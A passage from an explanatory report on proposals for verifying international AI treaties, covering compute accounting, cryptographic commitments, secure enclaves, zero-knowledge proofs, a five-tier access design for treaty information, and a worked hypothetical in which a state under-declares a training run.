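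The convention also excludes national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must respect international law. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state must admit inspectors to its military sites and can negotiate only how much they see.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, issued on 9 November 2026, is a political declaration rather than a treaty. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

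California's law lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. An alert promised under the Paris Call could reach those governments directly. But a company breaks no law if it delays its alert or decides that an incident was not serious.

No international body created for AI can compel a government or a company to disclose anything. The European Commission comes closest, because it can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It could require an American developer to explain how it tested a commercial model, but could not make the American government reveal how its armed forces use a military version.

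## Proposals for tiered access in an AI treaty body, 2025 and 2026

Calls for an international body with real powers over AI grew during 2026. At that year's United Nations General Assembly, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had just warned that isolated pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

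On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put it under credible, independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). That list does not specify who would evaluate the models or what the evaluators could read.

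No AI treaty committee exists, so the arrangements below are all proposals. Governments are still far from an agreement. GDN Online reports that the UN's first dialogue on AI between governments, in July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty.

### How researchers would handle the secrets

The most detailed technical proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts. They start from how companies train the largest models, on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. If a checker can account for nearly all the chips' working time, it can tell whether a state had enough left over for a forbidden training run.

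Each state would declare in confidence which large groups of chips it has and what it uses them for. The checker would then have to verify that the declarations are true and complete. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

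The proposals would protect secrets by having software examine the sensitive material and output only "pass" or "fail". The software could run a model without letting anyone read the model's individual weights. The inspected state would not see the test questions in advance, because that would make cheating easier. It could accept this because the output would reveal so little information.

A pass-or-fail rule protects secrets only if the treaty also limits the number of questions. Suppose a rival may choose any number and ask whether a state has more chips than that. The rival can find the exact count among a million possibilities with 20 questions by halving the range each time.

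Fixed tests also miss problems that nobody foresaw. Human inspectors could design new tests as they learn more, but they would have to see some intermediate results. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the amount of information that inspectors receive, or using AI systems as auditors and wiping their memory afterwards. AI auditors have become more realistic since the paper appeared, because AI systems can now handle much longer software tasks, but both sides would still have to trust the same auditor.

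An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), found that most verification methods needed years of research before anyone could use them, but that physical inspection can often take their place. For example, inspectors could check that only slow cables connect one group of 128 chips to the next. A model can answer users' questions over slow cables, but a large training run across many groups needs to move far more data. The inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code.

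The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. A technical body would have to protect commercial and state secrets, but also give those two countries everything it received or produced, unfiltered. The council could share sensitive information with other parties it invited to its discussions.

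Scher and colleagues argue that each of the two powers will insist on using its own analysts to check the other. That is probably true, but the draft's information-sharing rule conflicts with its protection for whistleblowers. If a Chinese engineer reports a secret Chinese project, the technical body must protect her identity and must also pass everything it receives to China. The Aarhus Convention avoids this problem by withholding a complainant's information from every government if the complainant fears retaliation. The draft also requires the council to approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either power could block an inspection of its own sites.

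### Checking a fact without seeing the secret

Three techniques from computer security could reduce how much a checker has to see.

A cryptographic commitment lets a state fix the contents of a record without revealing them. The state puts its record of chip use through a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. It gives the fingerprint to the checker and keeps the record. Changing a single digit in the record would change the fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to make a false record with the same fingerprint. The state therefore cannot substitute another record if the checker later asks to see the original.

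The state also adds a long random number to the record before making the fingerprint. Without it, a rival who guessed that the record contained only a chip count could fingerprint every number up to a million and look for a match. A state can seal each day's record separately, so inspectors can open the records for ten randomly chosen days and leave the rest sealed.

Software companies have used such fingerprints for decades, so the technique is ready. But a state can seal a false record as easily as a true one. The treaty would therefore have to require states to seal their records daily, before they know which days inspectors will ask about. Inspectors would also need independent evidence, such as power readings, to compare with the records.

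A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip where two parties can combine their secrets without showing them to each other. The state encrypts its model and the checker encrypts its test questions, so that only a program both have approved can unlock them. The chip runs the program and releases the result with a digital signature showing which program produced it. The checker learns whether the model passed without seeing the model.

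Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of this technology, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand a determined government. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A state under inspection would have the chips in its own building, with plenty of time to attack them. Engineers often cannot repair hardware flaws, and replacing four million advanced chips would cost about $120 billion.

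A jointly guarded computer room might be safer. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, while the state would control the doors, the cables and everything that left the room. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, but the rooms would still need to be built.

The third technique, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without saying which is red. Your friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, with about one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which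 ball is red.

A state could use the same principle to prove that the numbers in its sealed records total less than a legal limit. Proofs about simple sums are practical, and some cryptocurrencies use them to hide payment amounts. Proving that a large model produced a particular answer is much harder. Baker and colleagues estimated from published tests that such a proof took about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model normally. On one common chip, a mid-sized model could produce 668 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while a proof for a single token took 803 seconds. The methods they reviewed also revealed the model's basic design, which companies often keep secret.

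| Technique | What the checker learns | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | That a record has not changed since the state sealed it | In everyday use | The record may have been false from the start |
| Secure enclave | The result of an agreed test | In use commercially, but not proven against a hostile state | Flaws in the chip |
| Jointly guarded room | The result of an agreed test | Still to be built | Cost, and the need to guard it constantly |
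| Zero-knowledge proof | That a statement about sealed data is true | Practical for simple sums | Enormous cost for large models |

The findings on the readiness of enclaves and the computation needed for proofs come from Baker and colleagues in early 2025, and both technologies may have improved since. Even perfect enclaves and proofs would not reveal chips that a state had never declared. To find those, a treaty body would have to track chips from the factory or rely on informants and intelligence.

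### A design with five tiers

Baker and colleagues do not propose a particular organisation to do the checking. The draft by Scher and colleagues in effect has two levels of access, one for the United States and China and a lower one for everyone else. A treaty could instead combine their techniques with rules from older regimes and divide the information in each case into five tiers.

| Tier | Who has access | Who clears them | Who rules on secrecy claims | What follows if the state refuses |
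|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence: chip records, sensor readings, model weights | A few inspectors on site; only approved software reads the weights | The treaty's technical body, after the state has rejected a limited number of names | The lead inspector, then a secrecy panel within three days | The state must offer other proof, or inspectors assume the worst plausible figure |
| Technical conclusions: test results and estimates | The technical body's analysts and the state concerned | The technical body's security office | The secrecy panel | The state can add a reply but cannot remove a result |
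| Committee's file: conclusions, their reliability and the state's answer | Committee members, serving as individuals, and the state concerned | The security office, under the same rules for every nationality | The secrecy panel | The committee decides on the evidence it has and records the refusal |
| Parties' version: findings with ranges in place of exact figures | A few named officials from every party | Their own governments, which answer for any leak | The secrecy panel | The panel writes a summary itself |
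| Public finding: the conclusion and the main reasons | Everyone | Nobody | The secrecy panel, with an outside reviewer checking what it removed | The committee publishes without the state's consent |

The secrecy panel would have three permanent members, none of them from the state concerned, its accuser or the committee. A state that wanted to protect a passage would have to tell the panel which readers it feared, what harm they could do and how long the danger would last. The panel would read the passage and choose the least restrictive protection that would be adequate, which might mean giving a range instead of an exact figure, publishing a summary or delaying publication for some years. It could not let a state suppress the conclusion.

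At the site, the state could cover unrelated equipment under managed access, as at chemical plants. If it still refused to show something relevant, the committee would treat the refusal as a breach of procedure and could also presume that the state had broken the underlying rule. Baker and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent for this presumption. They also suggest milder first steps when the evidence is unclear, such as asking for an explanation, inspecting one site more closely or pausing some of the chips.

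Intelligence from another government would need its own rule, because the accused state has a right to answer the evidence against it. The government that supplied the intelligence could withhold it from the accused state, but the committee could then use it only to decide where to inspect. Only one or two officers of the technical body would see the names of informants, and no government would.

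Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors in person at regular intervals. These regular interviews would further protect informants. If inspectors interview everyone who worked on a project, the employer cannot identify an informant just by finding out who met the inspectors.

### A training run longer than declared

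A hypothetical case shows how the tiers would work. Kestria has joined a treaty that bans training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold California uses to decide which developers its law covers. Kestria declares in confidence that it trained a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of the Nvidia H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their standard unit. Because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, these averaged 40 per cent of full speed.

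A day has 86,400 seconds, so the declared total is:

20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is well under half the limit. But power readings from the data centre suggest that the chips were training for 150 days. Over that time they would have performed about 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 4 per cent more than the treaty allows.

Kestria replies that after day 60 the chips were running an older model to answer customers' questions, which is legal. The power readings alone cannot settle the matter. Even if Kestria is lying about the 90 days, the total depends on how fast the chips were running. At an average of 38 per cent of full speed, the total would be about 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just within the limit. The readings are therefore better evidence of a false declaration than of a breach.

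Kestria has sealed a record of its chips' work every day, as the treaty requires. Inspectors choose some of the disputed days at random and rerun short stretches of the recorded work in a jointly guarded room. The software reports that the work was training and belonged to the declared model. Another approved program adds up all 150 daily records and confirms the total of 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

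| Tier | What its readers learn about Kestria |
|---|---|
| Raw evidence | The site, the 20,000 chips, the power readings and the opened daily records; no person reads the weights |
| Technical conclusions | Training lasted 150 days and used 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the customer-service explanation failed its test |
| Committee's file | The same conclusions, how reliable they are and Kestria's reply, without the site or the chip count |
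| Parties' version | Kestria exceeded the limit by less than 10 per cent and declared less than half of the true total |
| Public finding | Kestria exceeded the limit, and its declaration left out more than half of the computing |

The last two versions leave out the length of the run because it would reveal the number of chips. If the public knew that Kestria had passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 150 days, anyone who assumed a typical chip speed and level of use could calculate that it had at least 19,300 chips. Without the length, the same total could come from 20,000 chips running for 150 days, 50,000 for 60 days or 100,000 for 30 days. Committee members could do the same calculation, which is one reason they need clearance.

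The public finding could state that Kestria trained a model beyond the treaty's limit and declared less than half of the computing it used. It could add that Kestria had a chance to respond to the evidence, that the committee had withheld details of the facility and the checks, and that an outside reviewer had found nothing in them that would change the conclusion. If the treaty body routinely used several methods to check every large site, the finding would not reveal which one had detected the violation.

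If Kestria refused to open its records, the inspectors would have only the power readings. Suppose these were consistent with average use of 36 to 44 per cent, which would put the total between 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.14 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The committee would follow the logic of Kyoto's conservative adjustments, count the higher figure and find a breach. The public finding should then state that the committee presumed the breach because Kestria withheld its records, and Kestria should have a fixed time to open them and correct the figure.

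The tests might also have supported Kestria's explanation. The committee would then have closed the case and added one to the count of inquiries that found no breach in its annual report, without naming Kestria.

### Objections to tiered access

Rival governments may refuse to clear each other's experts. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the inspected state and the state that asked for a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors, so either could delay the inspection by rejecting everyone. Limiting the number of rejections would prevent this. The treaty could also exclude nationals of both states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. This would be harder for AI because Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and most of the companies they list are American or Chinese.

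Under this design, few experts need access to the most sensitive material. Both sides can examine a test program before it runs, so neither has to trust the people who wrote it. In a jointly guarded room, the state's own guards search everyone who leaves. Some inspectors would still need clearance for site visits and interviews. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews. These measures make mistrust easier to manage, but they would not help if a government refused to admit anyone.

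Smaller states would have to trust findings based on evidence they cannot see. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them (allAfrica). Baker and colleagues offer some reassurance, since a third country could count on the United States and China to catch each other cheating. This works only while the two are rivals, and it fails if both are exceeding the limit and prefer to keep quiet, or if they agree to accuse a small state that has no powerful ally.

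The five-tier design is a better answer because every party would receive the same version of each finding. Small states could also elect some of the committee's members. In each case, the committee could choose two members by lot from countries without large AI industries to inspect some of the raw evidence in a secure room. The treaty's budget should cover any technical advisers they need. A harder, political problem is that the United States and China might refuse to join on equal terms. If so, the treaty could let them run their own checks on each other but still require the technical body to send its conclusions to the whole committee.

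States will also make false claims of secrecy. A government could call a commercial data centre a military one, especially if the treaty allowed lighter inspections at sensitive sites, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. The panel can reject weak claims, but it may struggle to judge claims about military secrets, and a government may defy its ruling.

The most effective remedy is to ensure that a state gains nothing by withholding evidence. For a limit on computing, the committee can usually do this by assuming the worst plausible figure. For a safety test, it could draw an adverse inference, as trade panels can, and treat the model as having failed. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further and would require any chips whose use the technical body could not verify to be switched off. This would be a powerful deterrent but could punish an honest government for a faulty sensor,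 so the state should first have a short time to offer other proof. A state granted lighter inspections at a military site should still have to prove its compliance, but by different means.

The most serious objection to tiered access is that nobody can undo a leak of model weights. The treaty body should therefore never collect them. It can enforce a limit on computing with chip counts, power readings and sealed records. Only some tests require the weights, and software can run those tests inside the inspected state and release only short answers. A model's weights might fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, while a pass-or-fail answer reveals one bit, so nobody could copy the model from the test results.

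This protects weights better than it protects training methods, which an inspector could remember, so the state should also be able to limit which code inspectors read. Sensors and test machines could also contain hidden spying devices. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides examine the equipment's designs, take apart a random sample and keep the equipment off the internet. Some risk would remain, but the weights could already be stolen from the developer's own computers, so a government deciding whether to join should consider how much inspections would add to that risk.
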